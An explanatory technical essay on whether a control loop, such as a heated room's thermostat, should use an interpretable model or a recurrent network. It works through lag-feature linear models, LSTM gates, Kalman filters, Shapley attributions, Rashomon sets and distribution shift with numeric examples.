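# Choosing between an interpretable model and a recurrent network for a control loop

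## The control loop and the two kinds of model

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which sensors measure a system, a controller computes a decision, and an action changes what the sensors measure next. Thermostats, chemical plants, insulin pumps and software that adds servers when demand rises all use control loops. Many of these loops now contain a model that engineers have fitted to past data, and operators often have to choose between two kinds. An interpretable model, such as a short linear model or a small decision tree, is one where a person can see from its parameters how each input changes the output. A recurrent network is a neural network that updates an internal list of numbers, its recurrent state, at each time step and uses that state to make predictions. It may predict better because the state can carry information from much earlier time steps, but people can't simply read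 off what the numbers represent.

### Four places for a model in the loop

In the seventeenth century, Cornelis Drebbel built an early control loop, an incubator for hens' eggs in which alcohol expanded when the air grew too hot and opened a lid. Ruddick (2026) describes it in *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, a doctoral thesis on home energy control. Modern plants divide the work among separate parts. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists sensors, controller hardware, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals that pass between them. The controller compares measurements with set points (target values), while outside disturbances keep changing the process and so the next measurements.

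In a room with an electric heater, a thermometer sends a reading every ten minutes, the controller sets the heater's power, and the next reading shows how the room responded. An open window is a disturbance. A model could advise a caretaker, who decides whether to turn up the heat when the model predicts a cold room by nine o'clock. It could supply forecasts to a controller that uses them in a separate calculation of the heating schedule. It could set the action directly, outputting the heater's power in kilowatts. Or it could trigger a shutdown, cutting the power when it predicts overheating.

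Google's data centres moved from recommended actions to automatic control of their cooling within two years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system, built by Google and DeepMind in 2016, that recommended energy-saving measures to staff. The operators learned from it, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to a passage from the team quoted in ITOps Times. The later system controls the cooling itself. Every five minutes, 9to5Google reports, thousands of sensors send readings to the cloud, neural networks predict how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system selects the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies a set of safety constraints. A local control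 system verifies the actions before applying them. The networks still make forecasts, but automated systems now carry out the resulting actions instead of staff.

The usefulness of a readable model depends partly on whether it advises a person or acts automatically. When it advises, a person can read its reasons before the action and still refuse it. In a five-minute automatic cycle, people mostly read the reasons afterwards, to find a fault. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners on AI in systems that run physical equipment, makes a similar distinction. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes, but problems in a system that directly influences control can escalate before the operators notice.

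Controllers that use forecasts usually run model predictive control. The controller has a model of the building and forecasts of weather, prices or occupancy. It computes a plan for, say, the next 24 hours, applies the first hour and then computes a new plan. Ruddick points out that engineers call such a controller "white-box" when every equation and parameter in its building model comes from knowledge of the system. The controller keeps that label even if its forecasts are learned from data, because the forecasts are only inputs. A controller that uses forecasts from an opaque recurrent network can therefore still be correctly called white-box.

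For shutdown, NIST's *Safety Instrumented System* defines a system of sensors, logic solvers and final control elements that takes a process to a safe state when the process violates "predetermined conditions". A learned model that outputs a probability of trouble does not meet that description until someone sets a threshold. The threshold determines the balance between needless stops and missed emergencies.

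### A linear model with lag features

Suppose the model's task is to forecast the room's temperature ten minutes ahead. A single reading does not show whether the room is warming or cooling, so an engineer adds lag features, which are earlier values of a signal that the model receives as separate inputs. Three readings each of indoor temperature, heater power and outdoor temperature make nine inputs, and the linear model is

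$$\hat{T}_{t+1} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_9x_9 ,$$

where each feature weight $w_j$ multiplies one input and $b$ is a constant. With the invented but plausible numbers below, one forecast comes out as follows.

| Input | Value | Feature weight | Feature contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature now | 20.0 °C | 1.20 | 24.00 |
| Indoor, 10 min ago | 19.8 °C | −0.20 | −3.96 |
| Indoor, 20 min ago | 19.5 °C | −0.04 | −0.78 |
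| Heater power now | 2.0 kW | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Heater, 10 min ago | 2.0 kW | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Heater, 20 min ago | 1.0 kW | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outdoor temperature now | 5.0 °C | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Outdoor, 10 min ago | 5.0 °C | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Outdoor, 20 min ago | 6.0 °C | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Constant | | | 0.10 |
| **Forecast** | | | **20.22 °C** |

The contributions make up the entire calculation. A caretaker can read from the table that one more kilowatt now would change the forecast by 0.20 degrees. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) attributes the readability of linear models to the fact that each parameter belongs to one input.

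Reading the weights still takes some care. Rudner and Toner give the example of a salary model in which a much larger weight on age than on years of schooling marks age as the more important determinant. That inference holds only if the two inputs vary on comparable scales. Measuring the heater in watts instead of kilowatts would shrink its weight a thousandfold without changing its contribution. The weights on current and past values of the same input also have to be read together. Since $1.20\,T_t - 0.20\,T_{t-1}$ equals $T_t + 0.20\,(T_t - T_{t-1})$, the forecast starts from the present temperature and adds a fifth of the rise over the last ten minutes. The weight of −0.20 on the temperature ten minutes ago therefore does not mean that past warmth cools the room.

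The engineer also decides in advance how far back the model's inputs go. Anything older than twenty minutes has no effect on this forecast. In *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave their forecasters vehicle counts at hand-chosen lags of 0, 1, 4, 14, 29 and 59 minutes, plus rolling statistics over hand-chosen windows of up to an hour.

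### What an LSTM carries forward

A recurrent network replaces that choice with training. The most familiar type is the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. At each step it takes the current inputs $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, and computes, in the standard form that *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) uses as its baseline,

$$\begin{aligned}
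i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $c_t$ and $h_t$ together form the recurrent state.

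The fifth line updates the cell value, which serves as the network's memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of the old cell value that is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result reaches the prediction and the next step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the gates the same way. For example, a unit with an old value of 0.8, a forget gate at 0.9, an input gate at 0.5 and a candidate of −0.2 has a new value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.62. With the output gate at 0.5, it passes on 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about 35 per cent of the stored value would remain after ten steps; at 0.99, about 90 per cent would. But the network recomputes the gates at every step from the inputs and its own last output, so the length of its memory varies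 with the data, which is not possible in a linear model with fixed lags.

The LSTM is much larger than the linear model, which has ten parameters, nine weights and a constant. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021) describes an LSTM layer as four blocks, each with a matrix and a list of constants, and *Gate-Variants of Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU) Neural Networks* (2017) gives the total number of parameters as $4(n^2 + nm + n)$ for $n$ units and $m$ inputs. With the same nine inputs and 64 units, that is 4 × (64 × 73 + 64) = 18,944, plus 65 parameters to turn the 64 outputs into one temperature. This slightly overstates the size an LSTM needs, since it could do without the lag features and take only the three current readings. That would only reduce the count to 17,408, because 16,384 of the original 18,944 parameters connect the previous output to the next step and only 2,304 multiply sensor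 readings.

Anyone can print the recurrent network's 18,944 parameters. Rudner and Toner object to the phrase "black box" because researchers can look at the parameters and understand the arithmetic, but can't connect the numbers to concepts that matter to people. One of the 64 cells may track the heat stored in the walls, but training doesn't require it to, and the same information could equally be spread over thirty cells.

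### The Kalman filter, a recurrent state with a meaning

It would be easy to blame the recurrence, and the Kalman filter shows that this is a mistake. Rudolf Kalman developed it in the late 1950s, and an extended version tracked the Apollo spacecraft on a very modest onboard computer. It too carries a state from step to step. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, start from two equations that an engineer writes down beforehand: $x_t = Fx_{t-1} + Gu_{t-1} + v_{t-1}$ for how the true state $x$ evolves under an input $u$, and $y_t = Hx_t + w_t$ for what the sensors report. The terms $v$ and $w$ are random noise with covariances $Q$ and $R$. The filter first predicts,

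$$\hat{x}_{t|t-1} = F\hat{x}_{t-1|t-1} + Gu_{t-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t|t-1} = F\Sigma_{t-1|t-1}F^\top + Q ,$$

and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement,

$$K_t = \Sigma_{t|t-1}H^\top\left(H\Sigma_{t|t-1}H^\top + R\right)^{-1}, \qquad \hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\left(y_t - H\hat{x}_{t|t-1}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate. The bracket on the right is the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the predicted measurement. The gain $K_t$ sets how much the innovation changes the estimate.

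In the heated room, the state is the true air temperature, which a noisy thermometer measures. The filter predicts 20.2 °C with a variance of 0.04, and the thermometer has a variance of 0.12, so the gain is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25. If the thermometer reads 20.6 °C, the innovation is 0.4 degrees and the estimate moves up by a quarter of that, to 20.3 °C. The gain would be lower with a noisier thermometer and higher with a less certain prediction.

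The gain, like the LSTM's gates, combines information carried forward from earlier steps with new input. But an engineer can identify every quantity in the filter and its units. Shlezinger and colleagues count this among the method's advantages, because its internal features have concrete meaning and one can explain how it reaches its estimates from the observations and the model. They also note that the filter has the lowest possible mean squared error when the system is linear with Gaussian noise and the equations are right, but performs considerably worse when the equations depart from the real system.

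Recurrence alone does not make a model opaque. The state of a Kalman filter is readable because a person assigned its meaning before any data came in. Fitting the matrices $F$ and $H$ freely to data makes the state unreadable even in this simple filter, because replacing the state with any invertible mixture of its numbers and adjusting the matrices to match gives identical predictions.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

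Ruddick adopts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's definition that an interpretable model provides its own explanations, and these match what it actually computes. The definition applies to the particular model more than to its type. Ruddick illustrates this by writing one battery rule, charge at 1 kW when the sun shines and discharge at 1 kW otherwise, as a neural network, a linear regression and a decision tree. With a sensor value $s$ of 1 or 0, the network and the regression both reduce to $2s - 1$. A network that small is easy to read, but a linear model with two thousand lag features would not be. The definition does not assume that a model must give up accuracy to stay readable.

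When nobody can read a model directly, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation of its behaviour after training. The quality of that explanation depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does. To measure fidelity, an engineer might fit a small decision tree to the LSTM's temperature forecasts and count how often the two agree to within a tenth of a degree. A tree with high fidelity can still be inaccurate, because it may reproduce the network's mistakes. Fidelity is not an issue for the linear model, because its ten numbers are both the model and the explanation.

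A post hoc explanation that divides one prediction among the inputs is an attribution. The best-known method, SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), rests on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the inputs in a subset $S$ have their actual values $x^*$ and the others vary as they do in the data. The share of input $j$ is

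$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what input $j$ adds once the inputs in $S$ are known, and the sum is a weighted average of this term over every possible $S$. With nine inputs, each input has 256 such subsets. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) notes that subsets of equal size have equal weight and that the weights add up to 1.

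For a linear model with independent inputs all this work collapses, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof. Knowing some inputs reveals nothing about the rest, so the unknown ones enter at their averages:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{k\in S} w_k x_k^* + \sum_{k\notin S} w_k\,\mathrm{E}[x_k].$$

Adding $j$ to $S$ swaps $w_j\mathrm{E}[x_j]$ for $w_jx_j^*$ and leaves every other term alone. The bracket therefore equals $w_j(x_j^* - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$ whatever $S$ is, and an average of identical numbers is that number:

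$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j^* - \mathrm{E}[x_j]).$$

The attribution is the feature weight times the distance of the input from its average. Say the room averages 20.0 °C indoors, 1.2 kW of heating and 7.0 °C outdoors. The average forecast is then 20.00 °C, and the Shapley values divide up the remaining 0.22 degrees. The heater's current power gets 0.20 × (2.0 − 1.2) = 0.16. The current indoor temperature, which contributed 24.00 in the table, gets zero, because it sits exactly at its average. Both accounts are correct; they answer with respect to different starting points, zero in one case and a typical day in the other. (The 2017 SHAP paper prints the starting point for linear models as the constant $b$, which makes the sum come out right only when the weighted averages of the inputs cancel.)

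This result assumes that the inputs are independent, but lag features are not, since indoor temperatures ten minutes apart are strongly correlated. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that, for linear models, versions of the method that account for this dependence split credit between correlated inputs, so the attribution no longer follows from the weights alone. Attributing a recurrent network's output to inputs many steps back is harder still.

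### Prediction error and the result of acting

A lower prediction error on recorded data does not guarantee that a model will help a control loop achieve its goal, such as a comfortable room at low cost. People usually compare models by this error, for example by holding back the last month of data and measuring how far the forecasts miss it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods that learn from reward, describes a model of limited capacity that predicts camera images. The model may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and fail to capture the small moving object that the controller needs to follow.

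*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) gives a small example of forecast errors that pass a standard check for bias but still mislead the controller. The next state is the present state plus the control input plus a disturbance $W$, and the controller is penalised by the squared distance of that state from a target. An error in the forecast of $W$ changes the estimated value of a plan in proportion to $z$, the signed distance from the target that the plan would leave if there were no disturbance. Suppose the forecast is 0.2 too low whenever $z$ is −1 and 0.2 too high whenever $z$ is +1, equally often, while the forecast of $W^2$ is right on average. The errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, average to zero. But the objective multiplies them by $-2z$, which makes each one +0.4, so the controller misjudges every plan in the same direction. Tuning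 forecasts to the decision does not always work best, however. In Preciado's synthetic test, a correction weighted by the decision cut the expected penalty by 2.59 per cent, while a generic correction of the same size cut it by 3.24 per cent.

A model's predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a controller performs with it. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that balances a pole, and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data covering the full range of states, they found no clear relation between how well a model predicted the next state and how well the controller did with it. They then took one cart model with a control score of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would worsen control without worsening prediction.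 The score fell to 98 while the predictive fit slightly improved. This shows that a test on recorded data can entirely miss a model that controls poorly, though a deliberate search cannot establish how common such models are.

Part of the problem is that the records reflect whatever controller was running at the time. If the old thermostat never let the room fall below 18 °C, the data contain nothing about how the room behaves at 15 °C, where a new controller may take it. Lambert and colleagues also found that models trained only on data from runs aimed at the task predicted poorly elsewhere. A readable weight doesn't help much here. The weight of 0.20 on heater power describes how the forecast changes with the heater, but the room itself may respond differently if the heater always ran hardest on the coldest days.

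The traffic study by Long and colleagues follows forecasts through to their effect on queues. Using 29 days of reconstructed demand from Xuancheng in China, they improved on a forecast from historical averages by about 4 per cent. They then gave the improved forecasts to a signal controller in a simulation of nine intersections, and compared it with the same controller planning as if no more vehicles would arrive. Time spent in queues was 6.09 per cent higher with the forecasts. The uncertainty interval runs from 12.94 per cent worse to 1.15 per cent better over only seven test days, so the result is no evidence that forecasts do harm. A more informative result is that queues were still 3.39 per cent longer when the controller knew future departures exactly. Only two of the nine intersections had more than one effective action to choose from, and the controller's model of how queues drain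 differed from the simulator's. In such a loop there is little reason to expect that a more accurate forecaster, recurrent or otherwise, would be worth using. An earlier version of the controller also used the full count for the current minute before the minute was over, a timing error that recorded data tend to hide.

Feedback can also compensate for a mediocre forecast. A controller that measures again at every step corrects errors before they build up, which is one reason *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) declines to rank controllers by comparing their models' forecasts. Simulation can still overstate how well a controller works. When Ruddick moved from simulation to emulated homes with real batteries and solar panels, both an interpretable tree-based controller and model predictive control did worse.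 The tree's training data had not represented the site well enough, and the predictive controller's live inputs were not reliable enough.

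## Theory: whether an interpretable model must be less accurate

In theory, an interpretable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, but the best-known argument for this depends on conditions that long sensor records often don't meet. The dispute goes back to "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), in which the statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into those who assume an equation, often a linear one, for how nature produces the data and those who use whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman sided with the second group but thought that gaining accuracy meant losing interpretability. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote, in a passage that Rudin (2025) quotes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

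Later writers drew this conflict as a chart of accuracy against interpretability, in which the more interpretable families of models are less accurate. DARPA, the US defence research agency, included one in the call for its programme on explainable AI. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale. Such charts still appear. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) has one, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) plots interpretability against expressivity, meaning the range of relationships a model can represent. The chart with expressivity is easier to defend, since a straight line cannot follow a curve however much data it gets. But greater expressivity improves predictions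 only if the relationship is curved and there is enough data to learn the curve.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim covers structured data with naturally meaningful features. She also counts more models as simple than Breiman does, including any that fits on an index card, such as a well-optimised small tree or an additive model, which adds up one curve per input. A linear model has to raise a predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age, while an additive model can let the risk level off.

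Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores, had told Breiman something similar. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called it an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy problems. The gaps on recorded data have to be measured, but there is also a theoretical argument for why they might be small.

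### The Rashomon set

Breiman's paper supplied the main ingredient of that argument. He noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ the average loss of model $f$ on the data, and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest loss. The set contains every model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

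$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

If the best forecaster for the heated room has an average error of 0.30 degrees and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the set contains every model in the class with an average error of 0.32 degrees or less.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. In one version of the argument, they treat the simple models as a random sample from a complex class. If 5 per cent of the models in the class are good, the chance that none of ninety simple models is good is $0.95^{90}$, or about 1 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent are good, that chance rises to about 91 per cent.

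Real simple models are not a random sample, so the main theorem replaces the random scatter with two other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it, and the loss must be smooth, changing by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. A simple model $f_1$ that lies within $\delta$ of the best model then satisfies

$$\hat{L}(f_1) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + K\delta ,$$

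which puts it in the Rashomon set whenever $K\delta \le \varepsilon$. For the average absolute error $K$ is 1, so in the heated room any simple model that stays within 0.02 degrees of the best one qualifies. A larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and so for more simple models.

The argument depends mainly on the closeness condition. A readable model that always forecasts within 0.02 degrees of the best network is almost as accurate, but it is hard to know whether such a model exists. A large set is evidence that one does, but not proof. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify, and suggest running several different kinds of algorithm as an indirect test. If they perform similarly, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this as a rule of thumb.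 An operator can run the test in an afternoon, but if every algorithm receives only the last twenty minutes of readings, the results can't show whether a longer history would improve the forecasts.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the large Rashomon sets of many datasets to randomness in the outcomes. If a classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, its loss, counted as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping each true label with probability 0.2 raises the error rate to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 and the variance to 0.19. The main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with the square root of the variance, so it becomes about 46 per cent larger if nothing else changes. An analyst who sees the wider gap in validation will choose a simpler class of models,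 and in a simpler class a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. They showed this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under further assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the analyst would have to simplify even if a complex process had generated the data.

Rudin states that the argument does not extend to vision and language, where large neural networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label has almost no randomness.

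### Whether sensor sequences qualify

Raw sensor sequences only partly meet these conditions. The theorems assume independent examples, but two readings taken ten minutes apart are nearly identical. A year of them gives 52,560 rows but far fewer independent examples. This is, if anything, a reason to prefer a small model, but the guarantees no longer apply as stated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) notes that training data almost never meet the assumption exactly, and that models typically work anyway if conditions stay close to those of the training data. A new controller may move conditions away from those in the training data.

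The lack of meaningful features is a bigger problem. One day of the room's three signals makes 432 inputs at one reading every ten minutes. At one reading per second, it makes 259,200, hardly any of which means much alone. The theorems do not establish that a short linear model or a small tree is close to a good recurrent network on inputs like these.

Noise is harder to judge because it depends on what data the model receives. A room's temperature may look random given only the last twenty minutes of data but be quite predictable from yesterday's heating. If an operator sees large errors and concludes that the problem is noisy and therefore suits a simple model, the real cause may be that the input history is too short.

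According to *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026), earlier work on Rashomon sets covered only static prediction. The paper defines a separate set for each lead time, since models that are equally good six hours ahead may not be equally good 24 hours ahead. It also claims to prove that in chaotic systems the set shrinks exponentially as the lead time grows. The proof assumes that forecasts that diverge must also differ in loss. This is false in general, because a forecast one degree too high and another one degree too low have the same squared error. The shrinkage therefore remains unproved, although the definition is useful.

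When a controller plans from a whole forecast path, two models with equal loss can still lead it to act differently. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) points out that the standard tests of equal accuracy compare only losses and do not describe how the forecasts differ. For example, two forecasts of heating demand could have the same average error even though one puts the morning peak an hour early and the other flattens it. The controller would heat the house differently depending on which forecast it used.

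*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the Rashomon effect from predictions to policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. The researchers found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but differ internally, for instance in their feature attributions. This finding does not show that any of the equivalent policies is readable.

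### What history adds

The theoretical case for recurrent networks is strongest when the sensors measure only part of the process. Suppose the thermometer reads 20.0 °C on two evenings, with the heater at the same power. On the first evening, the heater has run all day and the walls are warm. On the second, it has run for half an hour in a cold house. An hour later, the first room is at 20.2 °C and the second at 19.6 °C. A model that receives only the current readings has to make the same forecast for both. If the two cases are equally common, the best forecast under squared error is 19.9 °C, which is wrong by 0.3 °C every time. Neither more data nor a more flexible function of the same readings can reduce this error. The best possible forecast is the average outcome given all current and past readings, $\mathrm{E}[\,y_{t+1} \mid x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \ldots]$, which depends on the earlier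 readings unless the current ones already contain all the relevant information.

How much history the model needs depends on how slowly the hidden quantity changes. Let $m_t$ stand for the heat stored in the walls, expressed as an average of past heater power $u$, and let the influence of each reading shrink by a factor of 0.99 per step:

$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,u_t = 0.01\left(u_t + 0.99\,u_{t-1} + 0.99^2u_{t-2} + \cdots\right).$$

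The weights add up to 1, and the share outside the latest $n$ readings is $0.99^n$. With 30 lags, or five hours of ten-minute readings, about 74 per cent of the weight lies outside the window. With 300 lags, or just over two days, about 5 per cent does. The loss of accuracy may be proportionally smaller, because old readings are easy to guess from new ones when the heater runs steadily. Still, a linear model with 30 lags would miss most of the effect of the walls, and one with 300 lags for each of three signals would have 900 weights, which few people would call readable.

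An LSTM could store $m_t$ in one cell with its forget gate held at 0.99. But the equation above is an exponential moving average, so an engineer can compute $m_t$ with one line of code and give it to the linear model as a single feature. If the feature's weight is 0.5, each extra kilowatt of average heating over the past few days adds half a degree to the forecast. The feature is also easy to follow. When the heater switches to a steady 2 kW after a long time off, $m_t$ reaches 0.52 kW after 30 steps and 1.90 kW after 300.

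Like the Kalman filter's estimate, the moving average is a recurrent state that people can read. In the networks that Kale and colleagues used, the state follows

$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\,r_{t-1} + \alpha\tanh(W r_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}x_t + b).$$

If we remove the $\tanh$, the constant $b$ and the matrix $W$ that mixes the state's entries, each entry becomes a moving average of a fixed combination of the inputs, and the model keeps its long memory.

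Someone has to choose the decay of a moving average, but this is a modest difficulty, since three averages with factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 cover roughly ten, a hundred and a thousand steps. It is more serious when the length of the memory depends on events. Suppose an alarm closes a valve, which stays closed until somebody resets it, perhaps after an hour and perhaps after three days. A moving average of the alarm signal fades at the same rate in both cases, whereas an LSTM can learn to hold the value until the reset and then clear it. A linear model can also handle this case if an engineer who knows about the valve supplies its status as a feature. The theoretical advantage of the recurrent network is that it might find such a rule in the data when no engineer has thought of it.

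*Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) gives a medical example of memory that depends on circumstances. In records from a children's intensive care unit, a missing heart rate might mean that the patient had gone for a walk or that there was an emergency. A linear model could receive zero in place of the missing value, plus a flag marking the gap. If the weight on heart rate is 0.02 per beat and the weight on the flag is 1.8, the flag has the same effect as assuming 90 beats per minute for every patient. The linear model can therefore learn only a single substitute value, while a recurrent network can use earlier readings to interpret the gap.

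### The price of engineered features

The usual remedy is to give the linear model better features. From 13 measured variables, Lipton and colleagues built 624 features for the measurements (such as minimums, slopes and percentiles over several time windows) and 416 for the pattern of missing values. These features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression on raw inputs and the best LSTM. Lipton and colleagues then questioned whether the trade was worthwhile, because most notions of interpretability depend on features that people can understand. A linear model that needs a thousand intricate features to compete may lose its chief advantage, interpretability, while the network's inputs are still plain measurements.

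This is a good objection, and it gets stronger as features are added. The weight on "standard deviation of the missing-glucose flag over the last twelve hours" is visible, but it is hard to say what a nurse should do with it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the same trade-off for linear models with added polynomial terms, which become more accurate but less transparent as the terms multiply. For the heated room's nine inputs, all the squares and pairwise products would add 45 terms. A single moving average in kilowatts is still easy to interpret, and Rudin's index card is a reasonable test of whether an engineer has made the model too complex.

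Control engineers also like linear models for a reason unrelated to interpretability. With linear dynamics, finding the best action is usually a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably, as Tang (2026) explains in *Convex Hybrid Modeling*. This has made Koopman operator theory popular. It represents a nonlinear system as a linear one acting on infinitely many features, which is too many for anyone to read the model.

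Tang's own proposal is to combine a readable model with an opaque correction. Starting from a reference model $h^\circ$ that an engineer trusts, the method looks for the model $h$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(h(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h - h^\circ\rVert^2 .$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it depart further to fit the data. When Tang tried this on the boiling behaviour of a mixture of ethanol and toluene, with a crude textbook formula as the reference, only small values of $\lambda$ gave an accurate model, so much of the accuracy came from the opaque correction. A better reference formula needed a much smaller correction. An operator can therefore use the size of the correction to estimate how much of a model's accuracy depends on the part that nobody can interpret.

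### When conditions change

So far the comparison has assumed that the future resembles the data. When it does not, a linear model can win because it never learned the details that stopped being true. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out a simple case. Before the change, the true relationship is a linear part $\ell$ plus a nonlinear part $g_s$. Afterwards it is $\ell + g_t$. An ideal flexible model has learned $\ell + g_s$, and an ideal linear model has learned only $\ell$. After the change, the flexible model's mean squared error minus the linear model's is

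$$\lVert g_s\rVert^2 - 2\langle g_s, g_t\rangle ,$$

where the first term is the average square of $g_s$ and the angle brackets denote the average product of the two functions. If the nonlinear part keeps its shape but shrinks to a fraction $a$ of its former size, this equals $(1-2a)\lVert g_s\rVert^2$. The linear model is better when $a$ is below one half. At 0.4 it wins by a fifth of $\lVert g_s\rVert^2$, and at 0.6 it loses by the same amount.

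The result assumes that the linear part stays the same and that the inputs keep the same distribution, so it does not make linear models safe in general. Lin and colleagues stress that a linear model has no protection when the relationship that changes is itself linear. A replacement sensor might leave the input distribution unchanged, but a new controller usually changes it because it heats at different times.

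### Weights with the wrong sign

A controller that changes one input independently of the others can expose an error that no test on the old records would find. Suppose the true relationship is

$$y = -2x_1 + 0.3x_2 ,$$

and that in all the recorded data $x_2$ was exactly ten times $x_1$. Then $0.3x_2$ equals $3x_1$, and $y$ equals $x_1$. A model with weights of +1 and 0 fits every record perfectly, and so does any other pair of weights that satisfies $w_1 + 10w_2 = 1$. The fitting method picks one of them for reasons unrelated to the process. A method that prefers small squared weights arrives at about 0.01 and 0.10, and one that prefers small absolute weights at 0 and 0.1. None of these three has the right sign for $x_1$. Insulin and meals are a real case, since people who inject for what they eat make insulin look as if it raises blood sugar.

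The error is harmless for forecasting under the old routine. Suppose, however, that a controller sets $x_1$ alone, using the weights +1 and 0. At the start $x_1$ is 1, $x_2$ is 10 and $y$ is 1, and the target for $y$ is 3. The controller therefore raises $x_1$ to 3, but $x_2$ stays at 10, so $y$ falls to −6 + 3 = −3. The next measurement is 6 below the target, so the controller raises $x_1$ to 9, and $y$ falls to −15. Feedback can correct for a weight that is somewhat too large or too small, but when the sign is wrong, each correction moves $y$ further from the target.

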